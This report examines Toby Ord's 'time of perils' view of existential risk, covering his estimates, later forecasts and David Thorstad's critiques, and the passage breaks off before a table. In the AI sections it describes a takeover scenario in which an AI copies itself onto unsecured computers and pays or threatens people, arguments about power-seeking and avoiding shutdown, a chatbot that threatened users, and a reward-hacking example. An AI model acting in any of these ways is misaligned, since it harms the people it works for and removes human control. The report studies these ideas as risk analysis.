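# Toby Ord's "Precipice" and the "time of perils" view of existential risk

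## From the Trinity test to The Precipice, 1945–2020

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy it, and so would a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a permanently bad social order such as a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed billions of people would be horrific, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt over some centuries.

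Some existential risk is natural, such as the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes. The rest is anthropogenic, meaning it comes from human activity, and includes the risk from nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that existential risk is high now, because humans have recently acquired the means to destroy themselves, but will drop to a low level if humanity survives this period. Ord calls the period the Precipice. He thinks it began in 1945 and will end, well or badly, within a few centuries.

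Natural risk has a track record, which gives the hypothesis a baseline. *Homo sapiens* has lasted for about 2,000 centuries. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord supposes that natural hazards carried a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each century. The chance of surviving all 2,000 would then be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower. Ord takes the record to show that it is below about 1 in 2,000 per century, and his own estimate is nearer 1 in 10,000. The argument covers even undiscovered hazards, since humanity has lived with those too, but it assumes that natural risk has not been rising. There is no comparable record for anthropogenic risks such as nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century.

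### The bomb and the atmosphere

The question of whether a human act might end all human life first became a practical one in 1942, among the physicists planning the atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release a great deal of energy, and if that energy set off further fusions, the whole atmosphere might burn. According to Nautilus, Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, while Hans Bethe "didn't believe it from the first minute".

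Bethe was right. In recollections printed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he credits Emil Konopinski's calculations with settling the question. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, explained that hot air always radiates energy away faster than the fusion reactions can supply it, so the fire goes out. The report still recommended further work, because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

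The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was watching. By his own account, repeated in The Irish Times' review of *The Precipice*, his first thought on seeing the fireball was that the atmosphere really had caught fire. Ord dates the Precipice from this test, but his case depends on later developments rather than the ignition scare. Six years after Hiroshima, a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. In the 1980s scientists described nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises above the rain clouds, stays there for years and causes crops to fail around the world. A nuclear war could therefore kill people even in countries that had not been bombed. The few bombs available in 1945 could not have ended humanity, so the date marks the arrival of a kind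 of power that only later became large enough to do so.

### Sagan's time of perils and Parfit's hinge

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagines a history that may have repeated itself on many planets. Life evolves, then intelligence, then technology, and the inhabitants discover that their knowledge of nature can both save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass through safely, while others perish. Ord uses the passage as the epigraph to his first chapter.

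Besides the parable, Sagan lists dangerous technologies, giving the date each was invented and the date anyone first understood its harm. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but researchers found only in 1974 that these gases attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, and the global consequences of using them in large numbers became clear only in 1983. Sagan reasons from these long lags that we have probably created other dangers that nobody has noticed.

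Besides the limits, he proposed settling other worlds. He reasoned that objects from space hit every planet sooner or later, so a civilisation must become spacefaring to last. He also argued that self-sufficient settlements on several worlds would protect against man-made disasters, a claim that later writers dispute. He considered the alternative of giving up advanced technology under some strict authority, but thought it unstable because envy and ambition would eventually bring the technology back.

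Sagan observed that humanity had gained the power to destroy itself and the power to settle other planets within the same few centuries of Earth's 4.5-billion-year history. He used this against the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had estimated humanity's prospects from its age alone. Gott assumed that we are unlikely to be living near the very beginning or the very end of our species' history, and calculated that humanity would last between 12 years and 8 million years more. Sagan found the reasoning "vaporish". His reply already had the outline of the time of perils hypothesis. If the arrival of both powers makes our time special, he argued, then the near future is more dangerous than Gott's method implies and the far future, if we reach it, is safer.

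The time of perils view is easy to confuse with the idea that we live at the "hinge of history". The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history", and William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, turned the phrase into a claim about influence. He defines a time as influential in proportion to the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it for later. If the risk of extinction were high this century and nobody could do anything about it, the century would be perilous without being influential. A time could also be enormously influential without any risk of extinction, if people invented a technology (MacAskill's example is greater-than-human AI) that let them fix their own values in place indefinitely. This would be a lock-in, a state of the world that becomes very hard to change.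 MacAskill concludes that ours is probably not the most influential time of all.

Parfit did not separate influence from danger. The same passage describes the next few centuries as humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period", and Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill is discussing a different claim. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will go on to have a vast number of descendants. If we knew that to be true, preventing extinction would not be urgent, but Parfit's point was that it is. Although Mogensen is right about Parfit, MacAskill's distinction is still useful. In the rest of this report, "hinge of history" refers to influence and "time of perils" to danger.

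### Power, wisdom and the ledge

Ord begins with an account of how human power has grown. A lone human in the wilderness has little power, but humans have a remarkable ability to cooperate with one another and with the generations before them. Three revolutions multiplied human power. Farming, from about 10,000 years ago, cut the land needed to feed a person by a factor of a hundred, which made cities and states possible. The scientific method, from about 400 years ago, gave people a systematic way to find out how nature works. The Industrial Revolution then gave them access to the energy stored in fossil fuels.

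Ord stresses that most of the results have been good. Before the Industrial Revolution, 19 in 20 people lived on the equivalent of less than two dollars a day, compared with one in ten when he wrote, and life expectancy has risen from between 20 and 30 years to 72. He does not want to stop technological progress, because without it a natural disaster would eventually destroy humanity. But each increase in humanity's power also increased its ability to do harm, and on his account the threat humanity posed to itself first exceeded the threat from nature in 1945. He counts this as a fourth great transition, at least as significant as the earlier three.

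Ord follows Sagan in arguing that humanity's wisdom has not kept pace with its power. He uses "wisdom" to mean things like foresight, patience and the ability to coordinate. He tells Wiblin and colleagues that power has grown exponentially by many measures, but that wisdom and institutions have done so by few. One of his examples is the Biological Weapons Convention, the worldwide ban on such weapons, which had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

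This is the weakest step in the argument. Nobody can measure wisdom as they can explosive yield or economic output, and Ord's own chapter describes a good deal of moral progress, including rights for women, children and minorities, a turn away from violence, and concern for animals and the environment. His claim must therefore be that wisdom grows too slowly for people to manage the dangers they face. A few telling examples make this plausible but don't establish it. The problem is also harder than most because people usually learn caution by making mistakes, and nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, so the precautions have to be right before one happens.

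Ord compares human history to a journey through mountains. In the middle of the twentieth century, humanity came over a high pass and found that the only way on was a narrow path along a cliff, "a crumbling ledge on the brink of a precipice". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he says he means a stretch that we have to walk, not a cliff edge from which we can and should step back. The book is less consistent and does speak of pulling back from the precipice. The difference matters in practice because standing still on a crumbling ledge is no safer than walking. Ord also tells Fitch that he believes this is the most dangerous period humanity will ever encounter, which is a prediction about every future century.

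The Precipice differs from the Anthropocene, the geological epoch that scientists have proposed to mark the human transformation of the environment. Geological epochs typically last millions of years, whereas the Precipice is a period of human history, like the Enlightenment, that Ord defines by its level of risk. Both might officially begin with the first atomic test, but geologists would choose that date mainly for convenience, while Ord chooses it because nuclear weapons threaten our survival.

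### October 1962

In his opening chapters, Ord relies mainly on the Cuban Missile Crisis to show that the danger is real. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Two days later the United States blockaded the island and put its nuclear forces on DEFCON 2, the last level of alert before nuclear war. Kennedy had agreed with his advisers that if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the United States would strike Cuba immediately. On 27 October a Soviet general shot one down, against the orders of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy called off the strike.

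If he had not done so, the result would probably have been worse than anyone in Washington expected. American leaders assumed that the Soviets would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They did not know that Cuba held 158 nuclear warheads, more than 90 of them tactical weapons meant to destroy an invasion fleet. Khrushchev had at first let the local commander decide whether to fire these, and when he withdrew that authority he feared that his troops would disobey him. Fidel Castro was urging Khrushchev to use them if the Americans invaded.

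That same Saturday an American warship was dropping small depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, the crew were fainting from heat and carbon dioxide, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun. He ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, the captain and political officer could have launched the weapon on their own. But B-59 happened to be carrying the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface. Ord acknowledges that Savitsky might not have fired the torpedo even if Arkhipov had agreed.

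Shortly afterwards Kennedy told an adviser that the chance of nuclear war had been "somewhere between one out of three, and even". Paul Nitze, who advised Kennedy's war council, put it at 10 percent. Ord thinks both estimates were somewhat too high given what the two men knew, but roughly right given what was later revealed about Cuba. His own range is 10 to 50 percent.

Ord warns that this is the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, not the chance of the end of humanity. To get from one to the other, we need the probability that such a war would cause extinction or permanent collapse, an outcome he calls "far from certain". We can calculate an upper limit for that probability from his estimate that the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse over the whole twentieth century was about 1 in 100. Even if all of that risk had fallen in one week of October 1962, a 10 percent chance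 of war would imply at most a 10 percent chance that the war would cause such a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance of war would imply at most 2 percent. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that sane leaders who want to avoid a war can come close to starting one, but much weaker evidence about how often such wars would be existential catastrophes.

### One in six

Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about 1 in 6, with AI the largest contributor. He presents the figure as rough, because the risks are too complex for a simple mathematical model and no existential catastrophe has ever happened, which leaves no frequency to measure. He gives numbers anyway because people can take a phrase like "a grave risk" to mean anything from 1 percent to 99 percent. If humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom, he expects the risk to be higher next century and higher again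 in the century after that.

A risk of this size cannot go on for long. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 6 in every century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 5/6 multiplied by itself *n* times. After five centuries it is about 40 percent, after ten about 16 percent. The same sum for smaller risks looks quite different:

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
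|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

This is why Ord calls the present level of risk unsustainable and the Precipice short. Within a few centuries, humanity will either reduce the risk or be destroyed. The table also shows how much this conclusion depends on the risk estimate. At 1 percent per century, Ord concedes to Wiblin and colleagues, the period could perhaps last a very long time, though he thinks the case for reducing the risk would still be strong.

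The sum treats 1 in 6 as the true rate, but Ord's figure is a best guess made under great uncertainty. Suppose we think it equally likely that the real rate is 1 in 3 or zero. The risk for the coming century is still 1 in 6, but the chance of surviving five centuries is about 57 percent instead of 40, because in half the cases there is no danger at all. More importantly, the sum shows only that either risk will fall or we will not survive, which even a confirmed pessimist can accept. The time of perils hypothesis adds that survivors can expect to be safe, and this needs a separate argument.

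### Existential security

Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects passages from the book on what reaching that state would require. In them, Ord argues that humanity must preserve its potential by getting through the immediate dangers, and protect it by building lasting safeguards, so that comparable dangers either do not arise again or are handled competently from the start. He compares these two tasks to fighting the latest fire and making sure that fire will never again be a serious threat.

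Zero risk is not required, and Ord thinks that aiming for it might do harm. But a low risk is not enough if it stays constant. At 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5 percent of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead started at 1 percent and shrank by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be slightly over 90 percent, because the risks for all future centuries would add up to no more than 10 percent. Ord describes a risk budget for the whole of the future, which each generation must use sparingly because nobody can replenish it.

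A steady risk would also count as security if it were small enough. *What is existential security?* gives the example of 1 in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years. Either way, the standard is strict. Cutting the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 100 would be an immense achievement, but it would not meet Ord's standard for security.

Ord nevertheless expects humanity to survive. He argues that because the dangers come from human action, human action can deal with them, and that defeatism would make failure more likely. John Gibbons, who reviewed the book for The Irish Times, thought that some of its key conclusions owed as much to wishful thinking and techno-optimism as to philosophical reflection. Gibbons has a case here, since people may keep causing a danger even when they could stop, as the long history of arms races and polluted rivers suggests. Ord's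 optimism also requires the risk to start falling well before the end of the fourth century, because at a constant 1 in 6 per century, the chance of survival would be below 50% by then.

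## Why AI is the largest risk in Ord's account, and how the estimate has fared

Ord attributes more than half of the 1 in 6 to unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. *The Precipice* sets out his estimates for the next hundred years by cause:

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
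| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

Ord describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates. They imply that the Precipice would be much less dangerous without AI, though still dangerous. If the risks are independent, all the rows except AI combine to about 9 percent a century. At that rate humanity would have about a 63 percent chance of surviving five centuries, compared with 40 percent at Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6.

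Ord finds no clear mechanism by which nuclear war or climate change would wipe out humanity. He still assigns some risk to both because either would change the world so drastically that he cannot be sure people would survive. Engineered pandemics rank higher because someone may design a pathogen to kill, whereas a natural one usually spreads better if its hosts stay alive. Unlike these other hazards, an AI system might itself pursue a goal.

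### How Ord reaches 1 in 10

Humans decide what happens to orangutans and blackbirds, and Ord thinks this is because we are more intelligent and better able to communicate and work in teams. If we build machines that surpass us in these abilities, we give up that advantage and may lose control of our future, unless we have first given the machines goals that fit our own.

Ord tells Wiblin and colleagues that his 10 percent estimate of the risk from AI is the product of two others. He gives a 50 percent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future.

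Ord has better support for the 50 percent than for the 20 percent. He can back the 50 percent with surveys in which both AI experts and the public gave about that figure. His evidence for the 20 percent is the comparison with other species and the pessimism of the people working on alignment, who find the problem extremely difficult. That pessimism is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who think alignment is hard are more likely to go into the field.

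Ord argues that an AI system could take over without a robot body by getting people to act for it. Hitler and Stalin each began as one person and gained a large share of the world's military power this way. Ord imagines a system that copies itself onto millions of unsecured computers and then pays, threatens or tempts people into doing its physical work. He does not claim that it would kill everyone. Humans might survive as something useful to the system's goals, but they would have no say in what happened next, and he would count that as an existential catastrophe too.

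Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, raised the possibility that an obvious danger would be self-limiting, because nobody would switch on a machine they expected to ruin them. Ord replied that the prospect of mutual destruction had not stopped governments from building nuclear arsenals, and that some planners had even thought it an advantage. He also expects the evidence about AI to stay ambiguous. If some developers put the danger at 50 percent, some at 20 and some at 2, the ones who say 2 percent will go ahead, and they may well be the ones who are wrong.

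In the book, Ord concedes that AI is "the most speculative case for a major risk". Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this helps explain why AI ranks highest. He argues that when people first hear of a possible threat to humanity's survival, a credence of around 10 percent can be reasonable, and that further study will usually lower it. Climate researchers have well-tested models and a historical record to work with, but AI risk researchers have to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and present-day systems that may be very different from future ones, so their credence stays close to where it started.

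Garfinkel does not think this makes the worry irrational. Someone can consistently estimate the risk at 10 percent while thinking that a better understanding has a 90 percent chance of showing the danger to be negligible and a 10 percent chance of showing it to be nearly certain. Ord accepts much of this. He tells Wiblin and colleagues that a little new evidence could change his largest estimates the most, and that an estimate of 2 percent for AI would not be very different from his own.

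### The estimate since 2020

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed his four main risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions scenarios no longer looked realistic and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, because there was a war in Ukraine, the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia was about to expire, and the largest donor to work on reducing nuclear risk was pulling out. The record on pandemics was mixed, since scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year but governments had spent little on preparing for the next outbreak.

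Ord called the picture for AI mixed as well. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to beat an opponent and had no information about human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which were not inherently agents and had learned from about a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people should treat one another. Ord thought developers no longer had to worry about giving AI enough information about ethics, and that the difficulty now was getting AI to be guided by it. He also thought the models' abilities might level off near the human level, because humans had written the text they learned from.

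On the other hand, the largest companies in the world had begun to race each other, and Microsoft had released a chatbot that threatened users. Governments had at least started to respond. Ord gave no new probabilities because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and did not think any had changed that much.

Some of the reassuring points have since weakened. Companies have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks, and in some fields the models have passed the human level. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord discussed an AI system's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for decades. He found it impressive but doubted that such systems could choose interesting questions or invent new theories.

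Ord's research since 2025 has largely been about the pace of AI progress, and it mostly argues for caution about quick extrapolation. He looked at "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, more than two-thirds of their improvement came from letting them work on each problem for longer. Developers cannot keep increasing that time at the same rate, because they would need many more chips.

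In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an AI agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 19 minutes. An agent can therefore look close to replacing a worker when judged by the tasks it completes half the time, but still be far too unreliable when the work requires a higher success rate.

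In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Ord forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive. He defines this loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038. He gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years and a 10 percent chance of taking more than a hundred years.

In 2020, when Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, he gave smarter-than-human AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a century. He now gives transformative AI about 90 percent. The two thresholds differ, but both describe machines that could take control from humans. If the chance of catastrophe after arrival were still 20 percent, the AI risk would be 18 percent, and the total risk from all causes would rise from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 4. To keep the AI risk at 1 in 10, the chance of catastrophe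 after arrival would have to fall to about 11 percent. These calculations combine Ord's separate figures and are not his own forecast, but they show that the 1 in 10 estimate can't simply be carried forward.

Other forecasters expect AI to move faster. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders,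 called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2047 makes little direct difference to a risk measured over a century. The date matters more indirectly, because an earlier arrival would leave researchers less time to solve alignment and governments less time to agree on limits. Ord tells Wiblin that he cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he favours a moratorium on superintelligence.

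### Other people's numbers

The most systematic comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams, and then after reading other teams' arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The two groups' forecasts moved little closer together, despite months of discussion and prizes for persuasive arguments.

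These figures are lower than Ord's partly because they cover only extinction, while his 1 in 10 includes futures in which humans survive but lose control. That difference can hardly explain why his estimate is more than 25 times the superforecasters'. The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress. Each gave AI a less than 10 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. This is a reason to doubt their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to doubt their estimates of how dangerous it will be.

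Some prominent specialists now give far higher figures than Ord's. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He does not claim the number is precise, and says he gives it because several basic disputes about AI safety remain open (Irving, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). In September 2026 a researcher who had just left Anthropic wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone within a decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026).

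Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, gave the estimate with the shortest timeframe. In a November lecture, he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave his listeners dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, also quotes him as putting the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast as they can.

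| Forecaster | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI destroys humanity's potential | 100 years | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | To 2100 | 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI kills everyone | None given | About 50% |
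| Christiano, 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life | 1 year | Perhaps 20% |

The 2026 figures come from people who work on AI safety, and newspapers are most eager to quote such people when they are alarmed, so the figures are not a representative sample of expert opinion. By contrast, the mathematician Timothy Gowers recently agreed to advise a new AI safety institute, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) he declines to argue for any particular view because he is too uncertain.

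Estimates like these are useful for comparing dangers, but much less useful as predictions that anyone could later check. A century without an AI catastrophe would favour the superforecasters over Ord by only about 1.1 to 1, because he gave that outcome a 90 percent chance and they gave it over 99 percent. If everyone died, nobody would be left to check the estimates. Forecasts over short periods are easier to test. If someone put the risk at 20 percent every year, the chance of ten years in a row without a catastrophe would be only 11 percent, so ten such years would be good reason to doubt the estimate.

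Ord tells Wiblin and colleagues that people should act in much the same way whether the risk from AI is 2 percent or 10 percent. That is plausible for a government deciding whether to fund safety research, but the size of the risk matters more to the Precipice as a claim about history. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1 percent. If total existential risk were that low, Ord concedes, the Precipice could last a very long time.

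### Thorstad's case that the risk is overstated

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised what he regards as the two leading arguments for existential risk from AI. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) concerns the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate. For example, an AI system might take two months to design a better one, which would need only a month to design its own successor, and so on until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

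Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. The semiconductor industry, for example, needed about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace. The slowest part of a process also limits the speed of the whole, and progress eventually runs into physical limits. Enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance.

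Interviewed on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025, Thorstad said that critics often retreat to the weaker claim that AI will keep improving without accelerating. He acknowledged that others had built models to answer him. Such models are the best reply, and their results depend on how many times the quality of AI software doubles whenever the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI systems do the research, better software means more research. Each doubling in quality then takes less time than the last if the number is above one, even though ideas are getting harder to find, while progress slows if it is below one.

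Thorstad's own example points towards acceleration on this test. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while the number of chip researchers doubled about four times. His point about bottlenecks is stronger, because AI research needs chips and experiments as well as thought, so more thinkers cannot speed it up indefinitely. Ord has come to a similar view, telling Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous. The risk he puts at 1 in 10 depends on machines surpassing humans, which could happen gradually.

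Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), bears more directly on the 20 percent. Many writers argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all tend to seek it. Thorstad objects that this argument treats several different claims as one. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe from this argument has to show that AI systems will want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

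Thorstad agrees that developers will make AI systems whose goals are somewhat wrong, but such misalignment can be minor, as in a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The standard examples of worse failures involve simple systems, such as one that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. Language models understand instructions far better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

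Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which shows in a mathematical model that keeping options open is usually the best policy. An agent that allows itself to be shut down has only one state left, while an agent that keeps running can reach many. If we shuffle the agent's rewards among the possible states, it will do better by staying on in most of the shuffles. Thorstad replies that this reveals little about the agents people will actually build. He values helping an old lady across the street, for example, and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one.

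This is a good objection to using the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. The GPT-4o example is weaker, because it tests what a model knows about morality, not what it will do. Ord made this distinction in 2024 when he said the difficulty was making AI care. Microsoft's chatbot had also learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong before it threatened people.

Thorstad also sets a demanding standard by asking his opponents to show that a wide range of AI systems would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. The version of the argument he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is only that some misaligned systems would seek power over humans, and that the problem would grow until humanity lost control. A few such systems might be enough to cause this, though people would have a better chance of containing a few, perhaps with the help of other AI.

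Even if all of Thorstad's criticisms succeed, they would show only that the leading arguments do not establish that a catastrophe is likely. The chance could still be 20 percent. Thorstad thinks a danger that receives so much money and political attention should have a correspondingly strong argument behind it. Ord rejects the idea that the probability should start near zero until someone proves otherwise. Before looking at the details, he would put the chance that humans lose control to smarter machines between 5 and 95 percent. Much of their disagreement comes from their starting assumptions, because there is so little evidence to change either view.

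## David Thorstad's test of the framing, from 2022

In his papers on AI, Thorstad disputes that the risk is high. In an earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he granted that it is, but argued that a high level of existential risk often makes reducing that risk less valuable, because a civilisation that will probably perish soon anyway has less of a future to save. Most people would expect the opposite, since we usually do more about probable threats than about improbable ones. The journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* later accepted a revised version, *High risk, low reward*.

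Thorstad names two claims that people often hold together. Existential risk pessimism holds that existential risk this century is very high, say 20 percent, a little above Ord's 1 in 6. The astronomical value thesis holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Its supporters reason that the future could hold so many lives that even a tiny reduction in the risk would do more good than spending the same money on poverty or disease. The thesis is one of the main supports for longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority.

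Thorstad accepts the moral premises of the usual case for reducing existential risk. In his models, future lives count as much as present ones. He adds up the value of all of them and assumes that people should maximise expected value. A pessimist who accepts the usual case therefore can't reject his argument on moral grounds.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk, *r*, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The future is then worth the value of this century multiplied by the chance that we survive it, plus the value of the next multiplied by the chance that we survive both, and so on:

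V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999v.

Suppose that we can cut this century's risk by some fraction *f* but can't affect any later century. Our chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is *fr* multiplied by *v*/*r*, or *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it lowers the value of surviving in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 2 percent.

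The gain also cannot exceed *v*, even if we remove this century's risk entirely. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth. With a population of 8 billion, a trillionth of a century's value is about ten months of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good than that.

The pessimist's case for reducing risk is even weaker if we measure reductions in percentage points. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20 percent and *v* when it is 1 percent. So on this model, people who answer worries about extinction by saying that the risk is low are strengthening the case for reducing it.

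Some of the model's assumptions are plainly false, and Thorstad relaxes them to see whether the pessimist's argument then works. For example, future centuries may have more people, or happier ones. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth 0.5v, and if it grows with the square of the time, 4.5v. With squared growth and a risk of only 0.2 percent, the same proportional cut would be worth almost 50,000v, so growth adds far more to the value of reducing risk on the optimist's estimate of the risk than on the pessimist's.

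We might also reduce the risk in later centuries. A 10 percent cut in every century, from 20 to 18 percent, would raise the value of the future only from 4v to about 4.6v. A 90 percent cut in every century would raise it to 49v, but nobody knows how to achieve that. Enormous gains require a cut that is both permanent and nearly total, which is the existential security Ord hopes for.

### A perilous period that ends

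Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best way out is to be an optimist about later centuries. In his time of perils model, the risk stays at *r* for a perilous period of *N* centuries and then drops to a lower post-peril risk, *r_l*, for good. A future at the lower risk is worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. The gain from cutting this century's risk by the fraction *f* is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_SAFE

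The first term is the extra value during the perilous period, and it never exceeds *fv*. Only the second term can become large. Our action raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*, but to reach safety we must also survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries.

Take a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk, with two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent. V_SAFE is 999v. The first term is 0.1 × 0.36v, or 0.036v, and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or just under 16v. (The prose of both drafts has 160 centuries for this case, but their formula and table give 16.) Thorstad works out the gain for a range of cases:

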